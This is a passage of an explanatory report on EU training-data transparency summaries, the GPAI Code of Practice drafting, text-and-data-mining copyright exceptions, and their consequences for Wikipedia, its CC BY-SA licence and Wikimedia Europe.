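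The summary does not have to name individual works or pages, or give the proportions in which the developer mixed its sources. The Commission recommends but does not require that developers tell rightsholders on request whether they used content from a domain not on the list.

### What a summary can reveal about Wikipedia

A reader who wants to know whether a company trained a model on Wikipedia may find a clear answer or none, depending on how the text reached the model.

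| How the model got Wikipedia's text | What the summary must show |
|---|---|
| The developer crawled Wikipedia itself | wikipedia.org, if it is among the top domains |
| The developer downloaded Wikipedia's files as a public dataset | The dataset's name if it counts as large; otherwise a general description |
| The text was part of a public dataset of web pages | The name of that dataset if it is large, but not the sites in it |
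| Another company's model wrote training text that drew on Wikipedia | The name of that model, if it is on the market |
| A chatbot looks up Wikipedia while answering | Nothing, unless the model learns from what it reads |

The domain list is the most useful part. Wikipedia has so much text that it would almost certainly appear, even on a small company's list. But the list gives only names of the form "example.com", so all language editions share a single entry. A Latvian editor could not tell from the list whether the developer had used the Latvian edition.

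Wikipedia's own files are less likely to appear by name. The template counts a public dataset as large if it exceeds 3 per cent of all the public data of that type that the developer used. English Wikipedia has roughly 7 billion tokens. It would count as large only if the developer's public text datasets totalled less than about 230 billion tokens (7 billion ÷ 0.03), but leading models are trained on many trillions.

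A summary that names Wikipedia is good evidence that the model was trained on it, but its omission is only weak evidence that it wasn't. Even a clear entry doesn't show how important Wikipedia was to the model, because developers can repeat high-quality text several times in training without having to disclose it.

In the summary for one of its models, for example, the AI company Domyn names two public collections, HPLT and FineWeb-2, as sources of multilingual web text. Domyn reports that it did no crawling of its own, so it has no domains to list. Such collections contain pages from many sites, and a reader would have to search them to find out what they include from Wikipedia.

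### Drafting the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice covers developers' other duties, including the copyright policy. Independent experts wrote it between autumn 2024 and July 2025, with four working groups of outside participants. The first dealt with transparency and copyright, and the other three with systemic risk.

After the first draft in November 2024, the experts published a second on 19 December and a third on 11 March 2025. The final version came out on 10 July, ten weeks after the legal deadline. The AI Office counted more than 1,400 stakeholders and 1,600 written replies, according to figures published by CEPIC, an association of picture agencies. Only ten preselected people could speak at each working group meeting, according to MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*, so most participants had to make their case in writing.

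COMMUNIA joined the first working group, and one of its concerns was directly relevant to Wikipedia. The first draft committed developers to checking datasets they obtained from others and encouraged them to ask the supplier how it had handled opt-outs. That is practical when a data broker supplies the dataset under contract, but not when developers use Wikipedia, whose files anyone can download without asking. In its reply of 28 November, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), COMMUNIA therefore asked for an exception for openly licensed datasets unless the two sides had negotiated a contract. The developer would remain responsible for respecting opt-outs. The second draft addressed this concern by treating public and private datasets separately, and the final Code dropped the checks after criticism from all sides.

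A second dispute was about robots.txt, a file in which the operator of a website asks crawlers to stay away from certain pages. The drafters wanted a firm commitment to respect this file and only "best efforts" for other kinds of opt-out. COMMUNIA's *Our analysis of the 1st draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* explains why that was inadequate:

- The operator controls the file, but the rights often belong to someone else. On Wikipedia, the Foundation runs the servers and the volunteers hold the copyright.
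- The file has no general setting for "no AI training". The operator has to block each crawler by name, often without knowing what it is for.
- It is of little use for music and film, which mostly circulate outside the open web.

Rightsholders made the same complaint, and the final Code is stricter. Developers who sign it commit to respecting other machine-readable opt-outs if a standards body has adopted them or they are technically mature and widely used.

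The two camps disagreed about model output. The first draft would have required developers to take measures against infringing output from products that other companies built on their models. COMMUNIA objected that a text can resemble a protected work without infringing copyright, for instance as a parody or quotation, and that such measures would in effect require filters. The experts narrowed the wording with each draft. The final Code calls for "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" in the model itself to prevent it from unlawfully reproducing training content.

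COMMUNIA's reply to the second draft, *WG 1* (2025), was less successful. Filed on 15 January, it asked for a single public statement of each developer's copyright policy with a compulsory list of contents. The third draft only encouraged developers to publish a summary of the policy, and left rightsholders to ask for details about opt-outs individually. The final Code kept this arrangement, which COMMUNIA's *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) calls a missed opportunity. This matters because the copyright policy covers which opt-outs the crawlers respect, and the training-data summary largely omits that information.

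The Open Source Initiative sought a change on acceptable-use policies, the terms in which a developer forbids certain uses of its model. Open-source developers could not set such terms, because their licences must allow every use. In the organisation's *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules*, a staff member says the third draft solved the problem by making these policies optional for everyone, which was more than the organisation needed. In the final Code, open-source developers only have to warn users in the documentation that infringing copyright is illegal.

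### Wikimedia Europe's part in the Code

No public record shows that Wikimedia Europe joined a working group or commented on the Code in its own name. The AI Office kept replies confidential, so Wikimedia Europe could have sent one that was never published. But the monthly digests usually mention its submissions, and the July 2025 issue, for example, links to its comments on media freedom and on the Commission's plans to protect democracy but mentions none on the Code. COMMUNIA's two replies name only COMMUNIA. Wikimedia Europe's documented route into the process was therefore its membership of COMMUNIA.

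In the same issue, Dimi and Michele summarised the finished Code in a few lines. They mentioned the commitment on machine-readable opt-outs, noted that the rules on output were unspecific, and recommended COMMUNIA's "excellent assessment" for more detail. They left out the relief for open-source developers and the weaker disclosure rules.

They also wrongly called the Code "a delegated act under the AI regulation". A delegated act is binding legislation that the Commission adopts under powers from Parliament and the Council, either of which can block it. The Code is voluntary, and their own item reports that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Aleph Alpha had signed up and that Meta had declined. A company that declines the Code must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

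### Objections from three sides

On the day of the Code's release, CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, published a statement, *AI Act* (2025), calling the Code a disproportionate burden on AI providers.

Rightsholders thought the Code and the template demanded far too little. Culture Action Europe opposed the third draft in March 2025, partly because creators would have had to rely on robots.txt. The final version partly addressed this complaint. In May, Creativity Works! (2025), in *Creative & cultural sectors signal profound concerns*, accused the Commission of failing to respect "the spirit and the substance of the Act". On 30 July, News Media Europe's *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025) expressed formal dissatisfaction with the final Code and template and with the Commission's guidelines.

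The European Writers' Council's *GPAI Code of Practice and Template* (2025) describes both documents as "useless for enforcing the rights of authors". The council, which took part in all four working groups, complained among other things that companies did not have to invest in "unlearning", or removing a work's influence from a trained model. COMMUNIA had argued that unlearning was not technically feasible and that an opt-out should apply only to future training.

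Open Future, whose director of strategy sits on Wikimedia Europe's board, also wanted more disclosure, but for the benefit of researchers and the public as well as rightsholders. It had written a model template with the Mozilla Foundation. In Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025), Zuzanna Warso sees the model's influence in the range of interests the Commission recognises and in how the Commission's template sorts data sources. But the two organisations had also asked for precise figures on the size and make-up of datasets, and for a weighted list of the top 5 per cent of domains, or 100,000, for each type of data. The weights would have been the most useful addition for Wikipedia, because they would have given some idea of how much each site contributed.

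Warso also criticises the rule that developers rank domains "in a representative manner across all modalities". A company could read this as meaning a single list in which text sites crowd out sources of images, or rank domains by whichever measure reveals least. This gap probably matters more for small picture archives than for Wikipedia or Wikimedia Commons, the movement's media collection, which are large enough to appear under most measures.

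These critics did not all want the same remedy. Longer lists of domains would help rightsholders and researchers, while a duty to unlearn would help only rightsholders. Wikimedia's interest is closer to Open Future's, because Wikimedia's contributors have already licensed their work for reuse and have less need for a way to stop it.

### Enforcement and the published summaries

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand corrections to a summary and to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can check whether the developer filled in the template properly, but it will not check whether a particular work was in the training data. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 need no summary until August 2027. Open Future warned that companies might present new models as updates of old ones to use this delay.

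*GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker by the Irish research group AIAL, had found 80 summaries by December 2026. It lists another 46 models that, in AIAL's preliminary view, should have a summary but do not, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and several of Google's Gemini models. It also reports, citing the news site Euractiv, that the AI Office is investigating compliance.

AIAL has graded 64 of the summaries for transparency and usefulness. Seven received the top grade for usefulness, all from four smaller developers: Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative, OpenLLM France and Bria AI. Every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got a D+ for usefulness, and Google's two got a C. Small teams can complete the template well, which weakens the industry's complaint about the burden, at least for the template. But their task may be easier if they train mostly on public or licensed data, and they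 have fewer trade secrets to protect.

The tracker's overview does not record how many summaries name Wikipedia, so counting them requires opening each summary. AIAL says that finding the summaries was the hardest part of its work because developers publish them in no consistent place or format.

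## Copyright exceptions for AI training and Wikipedia as training data

### Whether training a model counts as mining

A training-data summary may show that a company trained a model on Wikipedia, but copyright law determines whether the company was allowed to copy the text. Developers in the EU rely mainly on Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive, which allows text and data mining unless the rightsholder has opted out. Developers and rightsholders disagree about whether this exception covers training generative models.

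The directive's definition of text and data mining favours developers because it fits training fairly well: the software processes text and adjusts the model's weights to capture statistical patterns. Recital 105 of the AI Act also implies that training can be mining, since it states that developers of general-purpose models need permission where a rightsholder has opted out.

EARE's *Joint statement on the European Parliament's own-initiative report on generative AI* (2026), written for researchers, universities, libraries and start-ups, goes further and claims that lawmakers introduced the exceptions explicitly to foster AI development, "including generative AI". That is doubtful because the directive dates from April 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT's release. The AI Act is better evidence of a link between the exceptions and generative AI.

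The main legal argument against developers relies on the "three-step test", under which EU law allows copyright exceptions only in special cases that do not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work and do not unreasonably harm the rightsholder. A model trained on novels can produce stories that compete with them, whereas a researcher's word counts do not. For this reason PACE, the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe (a human rights organisation separate from the EU), doubts that the exceptions apply to generative AI.

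A Munich court took a narrower view in November 2025, in a case that the music collecting society GEMA brought against OpenAI. It held that song lyrics memorised in a model were copies that the text and data mining exception did not cover. On this view, a developer may be allowed to copy works for analysis but still infringe copyright if the finished model retains them.

*Like Company v Google* is the first generative AI case before the EU's Court of Justice. Like Company, which runs Hungarian web portals, says that Google trained the models behind the Gemini chatbot on its articles and reproduced them in the chatbot's answers. On 3 November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the Court independently, proposed how it should rule.

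According to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), Advocate General Szpunar considers the questions about training hypothetical because nothing shows that Google trained on these articles. The press publishers' right also covers only "online use" of a press publication, and training is not such a use. Szpunar answered the questions anyway and concluded that the text and data mining exception generally permits training on protected works. The table of contents of his *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) shows that the three-step test did not change this conclusion.

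Szpunar's opinion is the most authoritative support so far for the developers' reading, but it does not bind the judges, who are still deliberating. He also warns that some of his views on hypothetical questions are provisional. If the Court agrees that those questions are inadmissible, it may not answer them.

The rest of the opinion is about answers for which Gemini looks up web pages. Whether such an answer infringes a publisher's reproduction right would depend on whether the chatbot accessed the article unlawfully, for instance by evading a paywall. It would also depend on whether the answer only reports facts or reuses the article's wording so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original.

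### The case for licensing and payment

Creators object that generative AI uses their work to make products that compete with it. The European Parliament's *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), a committee text of 25 February led by the German centre-right member Axel Voss, makes this case. A model can produce text, music and pictures cheaply and in vast amounts. If that drives down incomes in the cultural and creative sectors, where about 8 million people work, some creators will stop working, and developers will lose the fresh human work they need for training.

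The committee also argues that opting out does not protect creators in practice. It says current methods are often impractical and sees evidence that developers have ignored opt-outs, copied from pirated sources and failed to seek licences. An author who suspects this has little chance of proving it, because only the developer knows what was in the training data. Even an opt-out that works brings in no money, since it only lets an author refuse, and developers can by default use the work of authors who have not opted out for free.

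The committee's main requests were:

- voluntary collective licences for each sector, which authors could still refuse
- a central list of opt-outs, managed by the EU's intellectual property office
- an itemised list of the protected works that each developer used
- a presumption, where a developer has not been transparent, that it used a given work, unless it proves otherwise
- EU copyright law for every model on the EU market, wherever the developer trained it

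The committee opposed letting developers buy a global licence for a flat fee. Parliament adopted its resolution on 10 March 2026 (Euronews, *EU Parliament votes for ‘permanent’ fix for AI copyright*, 2026). The resolution is not legislation, but the Commission can use it to judge what a majority might support.

The argument about proof is the strongest part of this case, since AI developers hold nearly all the evidence. In its statement, EARE warns that a presumption of use would discourage European researchers and start-ups, and says it prefers proper enforcement of the existing disclosure rules. That concern is fair for a small team that trains on a public web archive and cannot list every work in it, but less persuasive for a large company that could keep such records. The itemised list would be harder to justify, and Wikimedia Europe and its allies had already rejected it in October 2023.

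Licensing may also do little for creators with weak bargaining power. A right to refuse is of little use to a publisher that depends on appearing in Google's services. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, counts 34 assumptions about the market in Szpunar's opinion, 18 of them without a source. The central assumption is that publishers can bargain, but Schrepel says no competition authority has found this.

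ALLEA (2026), the European federation of science academies, argues that text and data mining for research is distinct from training generative models, and that lawmakers should at least preserve Article 3, the research exception. This would protect universities even if lawmakers narrowed Article 4. It would help Wikipedia's volunteers much less, because most of them do not work for a research organisation or a museum and so depend on Article 4.

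### What Wikimedia Europe has said

Wikimedia Europe has followed the dispute without taking a full position. In December 2024, Dimi and Michele (2024) wrote that the opt-out "doesn't always seem to work smoothly". They also reported a proposal from the French technology lobby to replace it with extended licensing, which lets a collecting society license works even for authors who never joined it. This would be bad for Wikipedia, because a society might charge for text that its authors already offer for free. Dimi and Michele did not comment on the proposal.

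In early 2025 the French culture ministry invited only collecting societies to a roundtable on AI and copyright. Wikimédia France and like-minded organisations protested in an open letter and asked to be included. Dimi and Michele, who reported the protest, thought that AI would "heavily influence future copyright reforms" and that the text and data mining exceptions were "being tested in real life".

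Their July 2025 report picked out three points from Voss's first draft:

- The existing exceptions did not cover generative training, but lawmakers could extend them to it, with an opt-out.
- Developers should pay a levy or take licences for outputs that infringe copyright.
- Purely AI-generated content should stay outside copyright, with a clear public-domain status.

Dimi and Michele wrote that they "like some parts of the above" but didn't say which. The third point is the most likely, since Wikimedia projects can freely use public-domain material. The first would also have suited them, because it would have given training a clear legal basis. By February 2026 the committee had kept the point on the public domain but dropped the extension of the exceptions from its recommendations. It asked instead for clarification and separate licensing rules, which are less attractive to Wikimedia.

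The association has been more specific about copyright proposals that could restrict Wikimedia's own projects. Denmark is working on a bill that would use copyright law to protect people against AI imitations of their faces and voices. In July 2025 Dimi and Michele found it puzzling that these protections looked like personality rights. Wikimedia Europe reported in February 2026 that Wikimedia Denmark had since told the government the bill's exceptions were too narrow to protect everyone who uses the projects. The Commission advised Denmark to use a different kind of law.

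Wikimedia Europe has no known position paper on the mining exceptions. It may have replied to the Commission's autumn 2026 consultation on copyright, but no public record shows a reply. Two related documents do not establish its position. The Wikimedia Foundation's October 2026 brief to a US court comes from a separate organisation and concerns a different legal system. A July 2026 white paper for Wikimedia CH, the Swiss chapter, was co-written by a member of Wikimedia Europe's board but does not represent any organisation's position.

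### What Wikipedia's licence requires

Wikipedia's text is available under CC BY-SA, a Creative Commons licence. Anyone who shares the text publicly must credit the authors, link to the licence and indicate any changes. A link to the article is enough to credit the authors. Anyone who publishes an adaptation must also release it under the same licence or a compatible one, a condition known as "share-alike".

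A company that trains on Wikipedia articles may not have to credit the Wikipedians who wrote them, although many Wikipedians assume it does. There are two reasons. First, the licence's conditions apply only when someone shares the material, and a company that copies articles onto its own servers for training has not shared them. Second, the licence does not apply where a copyright exception already permits the use. Creative Commons wrote it that way so that a free licence would never take away freedoms that the law grants. If Article 4 covers training, the developer does not have to meet the licence's conditions.

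Suppose a company trains a chatbot on Wikipedia's article about the Atomium, and a user then asks about the building:

- The company copied the article for training. If the mining exception covers this, it owes no credit.
- The chatbot answers that the Atomium dates from 1958 and is 102 metres high. These are facts, which copyright does not protect, so again it owes no credit.
- The chatbot returns three paragraphs of the article almost word for word. The mining exception allows copying for analysis, not publishing the text, so the company normally has to give credit. If the chatbot has adapted the text, share-alike may apply too.

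It is less clear whether share-alike could apply to the model itself. It would apply only if the model contains a copy or adaptation of the articles and the company shares the model with the public. The Munich ruling on memorised lyrics supports the argument that a model contains copies of passages it can repeat, but not of the great majority of text, which it cannot reproduce.

Szpunar's distinction between facts and wording would not help Wikipedia much either. His opinion deals with a special right for press publishers, which an encyclopedia written by volunteers does not have, but ordinary copyright also protects wording and not facts. Readers mostly go to Wikipedia for facts, and a chatbot can restate those in different words.

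Opting Wikipedia out of the copyright exception would achieve little, because its licence already lets everyone copy the text. An AI company could continue training under the licence, whose conditions apply only when the company shares the text or an adaptation of it. Volunteers could change this only by adopting a more restrictive licence, which would be contrary to the project's purpose and would not affect the text they have already released.

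The movement also needs the exceptions for its own work. A volunteer who wants a program to check thousands of medical papers for retracted findings has to copy the papers first. If the publisher has opted out under Article 4, the volunteer needs permission. A general duty to buy licences would be worse for volunteers than for Google. So Wikimedians have good reason to defend the rules that let companies use Wikipedia without credit. They can still ask for credit as a matter of fairness, or because readers who follow a link may become editors or donors.

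### Crawlers and lost readers

Companies that copy Wikipedia also use its servers. In April 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation reported in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* that the bandwidth used to download images and video had grown by 50 per cent since January 2024. It attributed most of the growth to automated programs that collect training material.

Bots accounted for about 35 per cent of page views but at least 65 per cent of the most expensive traffic. The Foundation caches popular pages in data centres near readers, where serving them costs less. Human readers tend to want the same few pages at the same time. A crawler requests everything, including obscure articles that only the central servers hold, so its requests cost more on average.

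In *New User Trends on Wikipedia*, published in October 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation estimated that human page views had fallen by about 8 per cent compared with the same months of 2024. It made this estimate after improving its detection of bots that posed as people, because such bots had largely caused an apparent surge in readers that spring. The Foundation attributes the decline to search engines that answer questions directly, often with Wikipedia's content, and to young people's preference for video platforms. The figures are weaker evidence for these causes than for the decline itself.

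Parliament's committee took up part of this problem when it asked the Commission to examine the "sustainability of other publicly available resources such as online encyclopaedias, libraries and archives". It also wanted crawlers to identify themselves to the sites they visit. Creative Commons supports identification too, with safeguards for privacy and the public interest. Identification would help the Foundation slow or block the heaviest users.

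Copyright is poorly suited to controlling the cost of crawling. A public-domain photograph costs as much to serve as a protected one, and a company that has paid every author could still overload the servers. Article 4 lets a company copy pages it can lawfully access, but does not oblige the Foundation to deliver millions of them at whatever speed the company wants.

### Ways to pay for shared knowledge

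The Foundation already charges companies for Wikimedia Enterprise, a service that delivers the projects' free content in a convenient format with guaranteed reliability. In January 2026 the Foundation named Amazon, Meta and Microsoft among the customers. The service needs no new law and moves some heavy traffic off the public servers. But it is voluntary, and companies can still crawl the site or download the free files without paying.

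Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), written in October for the Commission's consultation, suggests a levy to support a general fund for the "open information ecosystem", without giving individual authors a right to payment. This would suit Wikipedia better than royalties, because it would be hard to pay so many pseudonymous authors individually. The brief outline does not specify who would pay, how much, or who would distribute the money. Creative Commons also wants a broader Article 3, a common standard for opt-outs and an EU registry of them. Wikimedia Europe has not publicly adopted these proposals.

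The German government wants AI companies to pay for what their systems generate. According to *Bundesregierung will Vergütung für KI-Output* (Cornelißen, 2026), providers would owe money when they generate content in the EU that competes with human work, even if no particular work is recognisable in it. Authors would not have to prove that a model was trained on their work, and EU law would apply even if the training took place in California. The government had not published the full proposal by late November. If collecting societies distributed the money to their members, Wikipedia's volunteers would probably receive very little.

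Pressure for some form of payment is growing. Euronews' *‘Time for action’* (2026) reported on 17 November that Germany and ten other countries wanted new copyright legislation for AI. Three days later, Hesse (2026) counted fifteen countries in *KI und Urheberrecht*, including France, Poland and Spain. They asked for fair payment, more transparency about training data and better enforcement, while AI companies would keep lawful access to protected works. Satellifacts' *UE / Droit d’auteur* (2026) reported thirteen on 3 December, possibly for a different text.

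Support from 15 governments would be significant because the Council normally needs 15 of the 27, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population, to adopt a law of this kind. Germany, France, Poland and Spain alone have just over half the population. However, governments can more easily agree that creators deserve payment than agree on who should pay them and for what.

The European Commission has not committed to a position. Its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) promises to examine the mining exceptions as part of its review of the 2019 directive, and to explore measures that would make licensing easier. The Commission was also finishing a study on a registry of opt-outs that would recognise works by their digital fingerprints. Such a registry would let an opt-out still apply when an image is copied from one site to another. It could also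 cause problems for Wikimedia Commons if someone registered a public-domain image as their own.

The European Commission's *Targeted consultation on a potential initiative for a better copyright environment* ran from 29 September to 3 November, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026). It covered AI, piracy of live events, payments to music performers and producers, and the relationship between copyright and research. The consultation's title cautiously describes the initiative as "potential".

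If a law entitled every author to a payment that no one could waive, a company might have to pay for Wikipedia's text despite its free licence. A second opinion from Szpunar concerns a Belgian law about payments from streaming and online platforms. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release of 19 November, *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026), he considers that EU law allows such payment schemes in principle, but that rightsholders must remain able to authorise use free of charge. If the Court agrees and applies the same principle to AI, lawmakers could make companies pay other authors without overriding the choice of Wikipedia's volunteers to share their work for free.
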